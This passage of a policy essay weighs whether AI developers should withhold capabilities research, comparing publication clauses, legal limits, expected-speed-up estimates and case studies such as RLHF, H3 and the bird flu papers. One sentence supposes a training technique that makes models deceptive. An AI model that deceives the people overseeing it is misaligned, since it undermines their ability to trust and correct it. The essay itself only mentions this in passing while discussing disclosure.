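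Conjecture keeps projects separate even inside the company because secrets are more likely to leak when more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them do. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%.

The company was still asking outsiders to serve as reviewers when it published the policy, and it planned to write better guidelines for choosing a project's status once it had some months of experience. The policy therefore gives much better guidance on handling a dangerous idea than on recognising one.

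Google DeepMind's rules are known only through the press. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was vetting papers more strictly, citing seven current and former scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that certain papers were embargoed for six months and that researchers needed several approvals. Some papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The reported aim was to keep competitors from benefiting.

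The reviewers apparently used their power for other purposes too. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A safety clause would give reviewers the same power, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a paper had been withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

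Zeki, a firm that tracks where researchers work, suggests that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers (Fortune, 2026). The evidence for this is thin, because the largest share of people who left DeepMind over twelve months, 25%, went to Anthropic, which says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research either.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the strictest text. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 1e24 operations and restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect. Restricted research includes general training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.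 Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would not be restricted.

An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and submit for review, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. They must also not help to share prohibited research by publishing, teaching, funding or hosting it.

The ban on research follows from the limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 1e24 operations would achieve what takes 8e25 today, so the limit would soon restrain very little.

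No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. A follow-up from the same team, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how to check compliance with such a ban but takes no position on where restricted research should begin.

| Rule | Work covered | Default | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Unspecified | Publish, but less over time | Not stated |
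| MIRI, 2018 | Most results | Keep private | MIRI, with no named person |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Information that speeds up AI capabilities | Start as secret if in doubt | Coordinator, project members and outsiders |
| Google DeepMind, as reported in 2025 | Strategically sensitive work on generative AI | Six-month wait for some papers | Several internal approvers |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Research towards superintelligence or against verification | Monitor or prohibit | An international office |

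### What a clause has to settle

A clause can define the work it covers by purpose or by effect, or it can cover all research. Anthropic's 2023 sentence defines the work by purpose, which is easy to apply unless a technique serves two purposes. MIRI's approach makes no such distinction, but under it a company with thousands of researchers would have to review nearly everything they wrote. Defining the work by effect best suits a commitment about pace, since that effect is what the commitment is meant to prevent, but someone then has to measure it.

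For training methods, the natural measure is the efficiency gain. The clause should name the method to compare against, the size of the test run and who runs it. It should also count the combined gain over time, because three papers that each bring a 1.3-fold gain could together bring a gain of about 2.2-fold.

A publication clause needs to specify which channels it covers as well as which work. If it mentions only papers, an engineer can still release the code, explain the method in a talk or describe it in a product's documentation. Patent offices also publish most applications after about eighteen months, and downloadable weights reveal a model's architecture. Covering every disclosure to anyone not bound by confidentiality is simpler than listing each channel. The clause can then exempt disclosures to regulators and embedded evaluators, as well as reports of wrongdoing.

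A default applies when nobody acts. Reviewers are busy, so a paper that needs approval may never be published if the review has no deadline, even though nobody judged it dangerous. If papers are instead released automatically when a deadline passes, a method that should have stayed private could be published through the same neglect. A company that keeps papers secret by default should therefore set a date for looking at each one again.

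A delay needs a starting point as well as a length. If a six-month delay starts at the discovery and the authors take five months to write it up, the delay adds only one month. Counting from the day they submit the draft avoids this. A large company may be unable to keep a method secret through a very long delay. Conjecture calculates that if 1,000 people know a method and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it secret, there is a 37% chance that nobody leaks it. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is doubtful. Even so, a delay of months is more realistic than one of ten years.

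Most clauses will need exemptions for methods that others have already published and for urgent safety findings. If a company discovers that a popular training technique makes models deceptive, it should be able to warn its competitors the same week.

The reports about DeepMind are a reason to keep publication decisions away from people responsible for the company's products or reputation. Including outsiders on the panel, as Conjecture intended, helps if they sign confidentiality agreements and can see the test results. None of the five texts gives authors a proper way to appeal. Conjecture's coordinator has the final say on most disputes, and the draft agreement only lets researchers ask for clarifications and changes to the categories. An author whose paper is blocked merely because it is embarrassing needs someone else to appeal to, and so does a colleague who thinks the panel has approved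 something dangerous.

The panel should record the date, the measured gain, the decision and the reasons, because nobody can audit the clause later without this record. The clause should expire unless the company renews it, because a threshold goes out of date. A method that beats the techniques of 2026 may be useless by 2029.

### Three clauses, drafted as illustrations

The first is a statement of practice.

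A clause written as a statement of practice could read, "We generally do not publish research whose main purpose is to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. We may make exceptions where publication has significant benefits."

A delay with review takes more words, because it has to create a procedure.

> **Example of delay with review.** This clause covers any training method that, alone or combined with methods we disclosed in the past year, needs at least a third less computation than the best publicly known method to match its results. Nobody may disclose such a method outside the company for six months after its authors submit it for review. A panel of five, including two outsiders, then releases it or extends the delay once, by up to six months, with written reasons. The panel may release material early if it is already public or urgently needed for safety. Authors and other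 staff may appeal to the board. The clause expires after two years unless the board renews it.

The prohibition is shorter again.

> **Illustration: prohibition above a threshold.** The company will not disclose any training method that, in its largest test, matches the best publicly known method with half the computation or less. The prohibition on a method ends once others have made it public. The board reviews the threshold every year.

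In the last two, "disclose" covers every channel, with the exemptions for regulators, evaluators and reports of wrongdoing.

### One paper under each clause

Suppose developer A from the earlier example, which trains with 1e26 operations, finds a new way of ordering its training text that halves the computation needed for training. Its researchers finish a paper and code on 1 March and want to present both at a summer conference. Rival B, which trains with 2e26 operations, doesn't know the method.

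Under the statement of practice, A's head of research could release the paper the next day or withhold it, because the clause fits either decision. To justify release, the authors might describe the paper's main purpose as understanding how models learn, or the company might count lower energy use as a significant benefit. If A publishes, B's next run is worth 4e26.

The delay holds the paper until at least 1 September, or until the following 1 March at the latest if the panel extends it. Meanwhile, A can train at an effective 2e26, which puts it level with B. B waits six to twelve months for the method, or less if it discovers the method itself. At Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of progress, a twofold gain is worth about three and a half months of the whole field's work, so even a six-month delay is long compared with the gain B would get from the paper.

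The prohibition keeps the paper private indefinitely, but only narrowly, because the method's saving is exactly at the threshold. If a repeat of the largest test showed a saving of 47%, A could publish at once. Real measurements vary by more than the gap between that result and the threshold. Muon reportedly needs 48–52% of the usual computation, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

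| Event | Statement of practice | Delay with review | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors ask to publish on 1 March | A may agree or refuse | No release before 1 September | A must refuse |
| An engineer explains the method in an April talk | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
| Another laboratory publishes it in June | No effect | Panel may release A's paper | Prohibition ends |
| A repeat test shows a saving of 47% | No effect | Delay continues | A may publish |
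| The method also makes models easier to monitor | Likely exception | Early release only if urgent | No exception |

A company could combine the last two clauses, so that a method just below the prohibition's threshold still has to wait. The last event is harder to plan for. Under the prohibition, nobody can authorize the release of a method that helps both safety and capabilities, so the company would have to break its rule, change it or withhold something useful. A panel can decide such a case, although it can decide wrongly.

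### Where the wording fails

The word "generally" sets no numerical limit on exceptions. A company that publishes two of its two hundred capabilities papers can truthfully say that it generally doesn't publish such work, and so can one that publishes sixty. A company that keeps the word should list the permitted exceptions and report how often it uses them.

"Significant" is worse, because its meaning depends on the speaker's interests. An author who wants a job offer will call a gain significant, but may call it modest when talking to the review panel. Scher and colleagues use such words ("materially", "significantly", "dramatically") and compensate by having an office interpret them.

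A number is better, but a company could still pick test conditions that make its method look weak, since tests of the same method can disagree as widely as they did for Muon. If the method's advantage grows with scale, the company could also test only small models. A stricter clause would count the largest gain that any credible test has shown, whoever ran it.

A clause that exempts methods labelled "alignment research" would not cover a technique like Constitutional AI, even if the technique also speeds up capability gains. Both illustrative clauses with a threshold avoid this problem because they apply whatever the method is for. However, they also delay the publication of some real safety work. A company can limit the delay by publishing the finding and the evaluation straight away and holding back only the part that makes training cheaper.

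No clause can stop departing staff from taking knowledge with them. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law forbid a researcher to give A's method to a new employer, but the researcher will still have a general sense of what works and which experiments failed. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, also doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. A clause can at least require confidentiality agreements that last as long as the delay. These agreements must not prevent people from reporting wrongdoing, and Scher and colleagues' draft voids any contract terms that would limit protected reports about violations.

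Partial disclosure is the hardest of these problems. If a company says it has halved its training costs, B learns that a large saving is possible. If the company adds that it did this by reordering the data, B also learns where to look and may need only a few weeks to work out the rest. Conjecture's policy would forbid both statements and more, but a company with customers and investors can't easily hide how well it is doing. A workable rule would let staff talk about results but not about how they were achieved.

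Leaving the crucial settings out of a paper may not help much either. Leahy guessed some of the details missing from the GPT-2 paper. Before approving a shortened paper, a panel could give it to engineers who had not worked on the project and see how much of the method they could reproduce. Splitting a method into several papers is another way round a threshold. The delay clause adds up gains over a year, but the prohibition as drafted does not, so A could avoid the prohibition by publishing its method in three instalments.

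### When competitors adopt a clause together

A developer that alone promises not to publish loses ground to rivals that keep reading others' research and never share their own. A joint promise would be fairer to that developer and would slow the field more. It would also raise questions under competition law, which places few limits on a company's own decision to keep its methods secret.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could characterise an agreement to slow development as one to restrict output or slow innovation. Lawfare explains that if a court considered a coordinated pause a restriction of output, the pause would be illegal per se, so the court would not weigh its benefits. Under the more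 lenient "rule of reason", the court would weigh the pause's benefits.

An agreement not to publish resembles a restriction of output less than a pause does. Each company could still train and sell the best models it can, and companies normally have no duty to explain their methods to competitors. But small developers depend on published methods much more than large ones do, and they could argue that the leading companies had agreed to cut off their supply. Researchers might add that the companies had agreed not to compete for staff by offering freedom to publish. No court appears to have ruled on these questions for AI.

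An agreement between competitors can break competition law even when its subject is worthy. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. But it also cites David Lawrence, a former policy director at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks that AI agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law already protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint purpose.

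Officials have encouraged companies to cooperate on safety but have shown little enthusiasm for exempting them from antitrust law. After Amodei called for coordination in September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist thought companies did not need one just to talk. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

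Existing guidance doesn't fit a publication clause well. In 2014 the American authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, whereas a publication clause is an agreement to share less. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also doubts that the 2014 guidance settles anything about coordinating the pace of development. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had closed a consultation on new ones in May 2026 without issuing a replacement.

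Companies can lower the risk through the agreement's design. Lawfare discusses a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test, and finds that the legal exposure depends on how binding the commitment is. For publication, the safest design would be a public template that each company adopts, applies and can abandon on its own. Companies should not send one another unpublished methods to prove they are following the rule, because that would give competitors the information the clause protects. They could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan in advance. But the looser the agreement, the less reason A has to believe B will keep to it.

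### When a state imposes the rule

A law would remove most of the competition-law problem, because companies that separately obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that never volunteered. But the First Amendment limits what the American government can forbid people to publish, a limit that doesn't apply to a private company's rules for its employees. Courts are especially wary of orders that stop a publication in advance.

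The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. As Scher and colleagues note, the government dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

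Other American rules are narrower. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications, and agencies have used it hundreds of times on cryptography. A company that did not apply to patent its training method would avoid such orders. Until 1996 the government also controlled the export of cryptographic techniques as military goods, which hampered their private development.

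Training methods would be harder to restrict than bomb designs because they have many more peaceful uses. People who model proteins or translate speech use the same optimizers, for example. A restriction would also affect many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. And a law with prison penalties needs a clearer boundary than "dramatically reduce". Researchers at a company can ask the panel what its clause means, but someone who could be prosecuted must be able to tell beforehand what is forbidden.

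The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects scientific research, though the EU may limit the right where necessary and proportionate. A six-month delay on publishing methods above a measured threshold would be easier to justify under that standard than an indefinite ban. It would probably be easier to defend in American courts too, although a compulsory delay would still prevent people from publishing while it lasted.

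Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with the publication and funding of research, since most scientists want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Conditions on public grants or government contracts would raise fewer constitutional problems than criminal penalties would. But frontier companies pay for most of their own research, so a condition on grants would mainly reach universities.

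A statute limited to large developers would cover the companies with the most valuable methods without restricting academic science. It would fail when a university researcher found the same method independently and posted it online. Extending the law to that researcher would close the gap, but courts would be most likely to strike down that version.

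## How to judge whether a particular paper should be published

Whoever imposes a publication clause, someone has to apply it to individual papers. A numerical threshold settles only some of these decisions. Several of the most disputed papers did not make training cheaper, and even a method that makes it much cheaper speeds up other developers only if they don't already have it.

### The questions a reviewer has to answer

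Under a commitment about pace, a reviewer needs answers to six questions:

1. How much does the method improve capability at the scale where frontier developers would use it?
2. Do rivals already have it?
3. If not, how soon would they find it without the paper?
4. Who has the computing power, data and skill to use it?
5. What gain in safety depends on publishing it?
6. Would a delay, or a version with parts left out, keep that gain?

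Reviewers can often save time by considering safety first. A company can benefit from its own safety technique without publishing it, so publication adds only what other people do with the paper, who might adopt the technique, find a mistake in it or build on it. If none of this is likely to make AI safer, the reviewer can recommend withholding the paper without estimating anything else. Most papers on faster optimizers would be withheld for this reason. The reviewer can recommend publication just as quickly if a paper has no foreseeable use for capabilities, such as a test of whether models give dangerous medical advice.

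Reviewers will rarely know which methods rivals already have. A rival's sudden price cut may mean that its models have become cheaper to train or run, but it may also just be a response to competition. Staff who used to work for the rival might know, but they owe it confidentiality. Reviewers can usually only estimate a probability, and they should write it down before they work out which decision it leads to.

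### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose a company finds a method that makes training 1.5 times more efficient, in a field where better methods triple efficiency every year. After t years of ordinary progress, efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^t. Setting that equal to 1.5 gives the method's worth in time:

t = ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months

A rival gains those 4.4 months only if it lacks the method and adopts it after reading the paper. Say the reviewer puts the chance that the main rival lacks it at 40%, and the chance that it would then adopt it at 50%:

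expected speed-up = 4.4 months × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 months

The table changes one input at a time, and then several together.

| Inputs | Expected speed-up in months |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 |
| Efficiency gain of 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency gain of 2 | 1.5 |
| Field improves twofold a year | 1.4 |
| Field improves tenfold a year | 0.4 |
| 10% chance that the rival lacks the method | 0.2 |
| 90% chance that the rival lacks the method | 2.0 |
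| 90% chance of adoption | 1.6 |
| Gain of 1.2, 10% chance of lacking it, 30% chance of adoption | 0.06 |
| Gain of 2, 80% chance of lacking it, 80% chance of adoption | 4.8 |

If the company withholds anything above one month, it would release this paper on the original inputs, but four of the seven single changes reverse that decision. The last two rows differ by a factor of about 80, though none of their inputs is absurd. Measurements of Muon alone differ by about as much as the two efficiency gains. Reviewers can therefore use the estimate to sort papers that are far from the threshold and to find which input they disagree about, but not to settle a close case. Whether the rival already has the method is the most influential input in the table and the one the company knows least about.

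The average of 0.9 months combines an 80% chance of no effect with a 20% chance of a 4.4-month gain. The chance that some rival gains rises with the number of rivals. If three rivals each have a 20% chance of gaining, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes the three outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for companies that hire from each other. The frontier also moves only if a rival that gains is near the front.

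The calculation leaves out rediscovery. If the rival would find the method by itself in two months, the paper can't bring any level of capability forward by more than two months, and the effect disappears once the rival would have caught up without it. Delaying publication by six months removes the whole effect if the rival would find the method within that time. If the rival would need two years, it still gets the method 18 months early.

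### Human feedback and Constitutional AI

Dual-purpose research is done for safety but also makes systems more capable or useful. The example people have argued about longest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions, and that the acceleration was small. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A commenter thought the acceleration was much larger, because RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success and ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and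 Microsoft. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become.

A reviewer who looked only at training efficiency would have missed this dispute, because RLHF makes a model more useful without reducing the computation needed to pretrain it. A more useful model attracts customers, whose money pays for larger models. The first of the six questions therefore has to cover usefulness as well as computation, though usefulness has no standard unit.

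The two also disagreed about rediscovery. Christiano thought somebody would certainly have used RLHF eventually. The commenter recalled that people working on RLHF had also defended it as work that might not otherwise happen. Both positions are hard to hold at once. The sooner others would have done the work, the less harm and the less good publishing it did. A reviewer should therefore use the same guess about rediscovery when judging harms and benefits.

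Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its work on Constitutional AI would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF, which is some evidence that publishing the RLHF work had a benefit. But Dario Amodei had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI, so Anthropic would have known about RLHF without any paper.

Publishing Constitutional AI improves safety mainly by letting other developers use the technique. They need the recipe to do that, so a version of the paper without it would lose most of the benefit. A delay would lose much less, because developers could still adopt the technique later. Publishing the written principles and test results immediately, and the recipe some months later, would probably have been a reasonable compromise, but a poor one if models already on the market were doing harm that the technique could prevent.

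Christiano also doubted that slowing progress early does much good. He expected most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, and thought that progress held back early would come faster later. If he is right, speeding up progress by a month does more harm now than it did in 2018, so a reviewer should be stricter today with a paper estimated to speed up progress by the same amount.

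### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and copy what followed it. They argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

In December of that year Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to improve state space models, a competitor to the Transformer. A Transformer compares every piece of text with every earlier piece, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length, but such models were worse at language. Fu and colleagues suspected that these models could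 not do what induction heads do.

They tested this with two artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a string of letters containing a special mark and must recall which letter followed the mark. In the other, it reads letters paired with numbers and must recall the number for a given letter. Two existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could do both tasks. They then trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text.

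| Model | Recall after a mark | Recall of pairs | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (existing state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (existing) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

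So a paper written partly for safety had fed into capabilities research within the year. It is less clear how much it contributed. H3 alone performed slightly worse than the Transformer. The mixed model beat the Transformer, but the older Gated State Spaces design did almost as well as the mixed model once it had the same two attention layers (the part of a Transformer that compares tokens). The layer inspired by induction heads therefore explains little of the mixed model's advantage in perplexity.

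*Interpretability externalities case study* presents H3 as a real example of safety work contributing to capabilities. In the online discussion of it, one commenter knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had reached the best models or survived at larger scale. That assessment may have been premature, since Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, has now been used in large hybrid models from Nvidia and others. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* goes further and credits the study of attention mechanisms with numerous fundamental improvements, though it also counts informal analysis as interpretability.

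A reviewer in early 2022 would have estimated the gain at zero, because the induction-heads work contained no method for making training cheaper. The gain came after other people turned an idea from the work into a design. A rule strict enough to stop that paper would probably have stopped most interpretability research.

### The argument over publishing interpretability

H3 helped to start a debate among safety researchers. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer. They favour publishing unless the work advances capabilities more than alignment, because publishing attracts researchers, exposes mistakes and helps newcomers get noticed. They would send work with a high potential for capabilities to a small trusted circle first and publish the rest widely. They see very little risk in finding one more example of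 a known mechanism, and much more in a foundational insight into how networks work. They also warn that a few papers have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

Both sides of the debate rely on the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. One commenter concluded that publishing must be good for safety's relative progress, because each interpretability result adds a lot to the small field of safety and little to the large field of capabilities. Others thought capabilities researchers would make more use of any insight that helps both fields, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. The first argument seems better for results with a specific safety use, such as a way to detect deception, and the second for general insights into how networks learn.

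Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy and thought beginners worry far too much about it. He also thought research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing, and Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, said something similar. On that view, researchers would decide at the start of a project, when they have less invested in the answer but also know less about what they will find. Soares, who wrote MIRI's publication rule, ideally wanted a large community whose members share freely with each other, tell outsiders nothing and promise not to use the results for capabilities. Nobody in the discussion knew how to build one. For lack of a better idea, James Payor, who also wanted less publishing, suggested keeping work inside a single research group.

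The most concrete argument for openness came from a writer called 1a3orn, whom one commenter quoted at length. 1a3orn argued that interpretability tools, like cars or programming libraries, get better because thousands of people use them and make small changes. In exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models fairly easily, 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years than they would otherwise be. Few people in these debates say how much acceleration they would accept. By that standard, a paper expected to speed up capabilities by 0.9 months would be worth publishing if it contributed more than about 15% of what such a toolkit needs.

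Several participants agreed that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far because it wasn't yet very good. One of them, who signed as Lucius, thought that the understanding needed to align a model would also allow large gains in capability. If so, the harmlessness of past papers doesn't show that later ones will be harmless, and a policy of publishing freely should include a condition for ending it. A company could, for instance, start reviewing every interpretability paper once an insight from one of its tools has measurably cut the cost of a training run.

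### Scaling laws and OpenAI's perplexity figures

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors decrease as developers add parameters, data and computation. Several future founders of Anthropic worked them out in 2019, and Anthropic says the same team then led the training of GPT-3, an effort "justified in part by these results".

A scaling law can help a developer divide its budget better, but its larger effect is to increase the budget, because it gives investors a reason to believe that a bigger training run will pay off. In the invented field, a rival that triples its computation gains as much effective compute as it would from a year of better methods, and the estimate above would not include that gain. Scaling laws are also valuable for safety because they let people outside the companies foresee rapid progress. It wouldn't help much for the company to withhold the exact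 formulas and publish only the finding that larger models get predictably better, because that finding attracts the money.

The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, in Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A language model gives a probability p to each piece of text that could come next. Log-perplexity averages −ln p over the pieces that actually came next in a test text that the model hasn't seen:

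log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the score. GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. A score of 0.76 lowers that to about 2.1 options. The test text was part of OpenAI's internal code.

A competitor can also learn from the figures which research is worth pursuing. thezvi reads the graph as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. A competitor that thought pretraining could yield little further improvement now has a reason to reconsider.

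The safety gain depends on publication more directly here than in most cases, because companies can't agree on a limit in a unit that none of them reports. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and wants companies to have norms for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them. Microsoft responded by reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and splits text into pieces in the same way. Few other companies could do both. Anthropic published nothing comparable. As thezvi notes, it was in the quiet period after its share offering, which lasted until 14 December, and securities law may have made disclosure risky.

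Embedded evaluators could have compared the numbers in confidence, which would have revealed less to competitors. But that would have given the public and lawmakers nothing to judge a proposed limit by. A long delay would have been worse, because Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

Perplexity is the weak point, because training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, so a small drop near that limit may mean a large gain in ability. OpenAI's decision to publish still looks right, because the downside was modest and companies can negotiate over even a flawed measure.

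### Mathematical results from unreleased models

According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one began to solve them. The case for publishing a model's proof of an ordinary theorem is easy. Mathematicians can check and use the proof, and outsiders get evidence of what an unreleased model can do. The proof doesn't explain how to train the model that found it. Competitors do learn from it how far ahead unreleased models are, and they can add it to their training data, which makes it somewhat more useful to them than a benchmark score.

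Cryptography is the exception. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, relays a claim by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that AI companies are withholding major but harmless cryptographic results. Aaronson also takes seriously the rumours that they have found dangerous ones. The claim is second-hand and gives no details, but a company could plausibly have to decide whether to publish such a result.

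Suppose a model found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used on the internet. The risk of misuse would matter far more than the months by which publication might speed up AI research, because anyone with a computer could use the method at once. Banks and governments would need a warning so that they could change their encryption, but the warning wouldn't have to include the method. The company could prove its claim by factoring a large number that someone else had chosen, and publish the method once the important systems had moved to safer encryption, which could take many years.

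The Algorithmic Bridge argues that such a secret can be kept by locking up the model, since no human could make the discovery alone. This works only until another company's model can make the same discovery. The time available to change the encryption therefore depends on how fast rivals improve and on the methods they read about.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have more experience than AI companies with reviewing individual papers for danger. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, examined two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Each group had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would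 let others make such viruses.

The advice wasn't binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to cut the details if the US government developed a mechanism to accompany the cuts. The board wanted a way to give the full data to people with a legitimate need for it. In March 2012 it was still calling for one and mentioned unresolved legal questions.

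After the authors revised their papers and presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting, the board met again and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought Fouchier's did. All 18 members had read the same manuscript and questioned its authors, yet a third of them disagreed with the rest about what it would enable.

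A government can also overrule the reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health accepted the new advice in April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers appeared that spring and summer, so the whole process delayed them by several months.

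AI companies could not use NSABB's publication test unchanged. The board supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a serious near-term danger, or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. A paper describing a way to make every large developer's training 1.5 times more efficient would pass, because any harm would come later and through other companies' decisions. The board's advice that institutions identify dangerous work early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready, does suit AI research, and is close to what Nanda and Casper recommend for interpretability.

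### Giving different readers different versions

The mechanism missing in 2012 existed by 2025 for at least one paper. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence codes for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from that software, and how to fix the software. *Science* published the article openly. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the more sensitive data and code and checks who is asking and why before granting access.

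This arrangement suits a paper whose legitimate users are few and easy to identify. The people who most need the details sell or study screening software, and hardly anyone else has a good reason to ask for them. It would work much less well for a training method, such as a faster optimizer. Frontier developers are best able to use one, so they would be the first to qualify for access, even though a commitment about pace is meant to avoid speeding them up.

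For interpretability and other dual-purpose work, tiered access looks more promising. Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits could receive the full method, while everyone else reads only the findings. But many of these researchers later take jobs at AI companies, and ideas are harder to restrict than datasets. Tiered access would probably delay a method's spread by months, which may be enough if rivals would soon find it anyway.

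### How often two committees disagree

Two panels could reach different answers even if both ask good questions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how often committees disagree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) found that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and that, as in 2014, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because most submissions are rejected, two committees choosing at random would still agree on about 64% of papers at the 2014 acceptance rate. The real committees agreed more often than that, but not by as much as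 many researchers had assumed.

The 2021 reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to what a publication panel does. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not random, but each committee did not flag most of the papers that concerned the other.

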